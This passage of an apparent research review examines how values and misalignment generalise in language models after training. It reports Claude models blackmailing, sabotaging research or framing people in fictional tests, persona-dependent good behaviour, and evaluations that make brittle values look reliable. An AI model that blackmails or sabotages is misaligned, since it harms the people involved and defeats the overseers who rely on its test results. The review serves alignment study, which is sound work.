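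Anthropic reached similar conclusions with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

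Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations that were less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This training matched the best result from the similar situations, a rate of about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model applied what it had learned from advising other people to its own actions, so the same evaluation seems to have carried over from one role to another.

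It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reasons. While preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values Claude should have. When the researchers left out this step, the rate rose to 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in many ways besides adding better reasons.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the test, and its rate of blackmail in the test was close to zero. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Because the test resembled the training, it made a brittle value look reliable.

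Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a fictional situation had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude persona. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of these texts were about blackmail. Even after training on such documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

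Two other studies test the connection between principles and behaviour more directly. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about principles in the prompt. On new principles, five models trained this way won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons with models that had only received instructions. The training also helped in finance and medicine, which it had not covered. However, a model that can follow whatever principles someone gives it has a general skill rather than a value of its own, and it could presumably apply a bad principle just as well.

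*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the principles it states agree with how it behaves. Agreement improved even for principles that were not in the training data. This result addresses whether an evaluation determines what a model does, but a model can also reach agreement by stating worse principles, so agreement isn't worth much unless the principles are good to begin with.

### Whether internal measurements predict what transfers

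If shared representations explain why values carry over, measuring them should help predict which languages the values carry over to. Li, Yong and Bach tested this for toxicity by checking how often they could match a prompt in another language to its English translation by comparing mGPT's internal states. Languages with more matches had larger reductions in toxicity after the English training, with a correlation of 0.73. The match rate thus accounted for about half of the variation in toxicity reduction between languages (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

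Shared representations may be only part of the reason this prediction is good. The languages that improved most, such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, are related to English and use the same alphabet. Those that improved least, such as Hindi, Korean and Arabic, also had less text in mGPT's training data. Each of these differences could affect both the matches and the reduction in toxicity.

Predicting which values will change together is harder. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate models on each of 49 of them. They then measured how this affected the others, using more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model acts on a value in a proportion a of the relevant scenarios before the training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

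(a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the proportion rises, and

(a′ − a) ÷ a if it falls.

For example, suppose a model acts on honesty 60% of the time. If training on another value raises this to 80%, the effect on honesty is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to 100%. If the training lowers it to 30%, the effect is −0.3 ÷ 0.6 = −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were to each other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the effects (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between a model's internal states when it applied the values predicted them much better (0.45), though the best possible score for this kind of prediction was about 0.89. The internal similarities were also much the same in models from different developers. So models seem to share a structure that affects which values change together,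 and that structure doesn't match how people describe those values.

Internal measurements also give some warning of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Misaligned behaviour appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature had become noticeably more active at only 5%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's states before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further between tasks that the model had learned well. The researchers suggest that such tasks may rely on shared computations, but they didn't test this.

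In these experiments, transfer was broadest when training acted on something the model already represented generally, such as toxic language or a villainous character, or when it included the reasons for the desired behaviour. Transfer was weakest in languages with little training text, and when the training examples closely resembled the test but later situations did not. Shared features predicted differences between languages fairly well in the toxicity study, but differences between values only moderately. They are least useful for judging whether a model has learned the intended value, since the two copies of Llama were trained on the same examples of cheese preferences but learned different values.

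The experiments provide the least evidence about whether a consideration keeps its proper weight when circumstances change. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this by using scenarios in which values conflict, but an average over many scenarios can hide the cases in which a value should have given way. For example, a model that objected to bluffing at poker as strongly as to deceiving a patient would score well on honesty.
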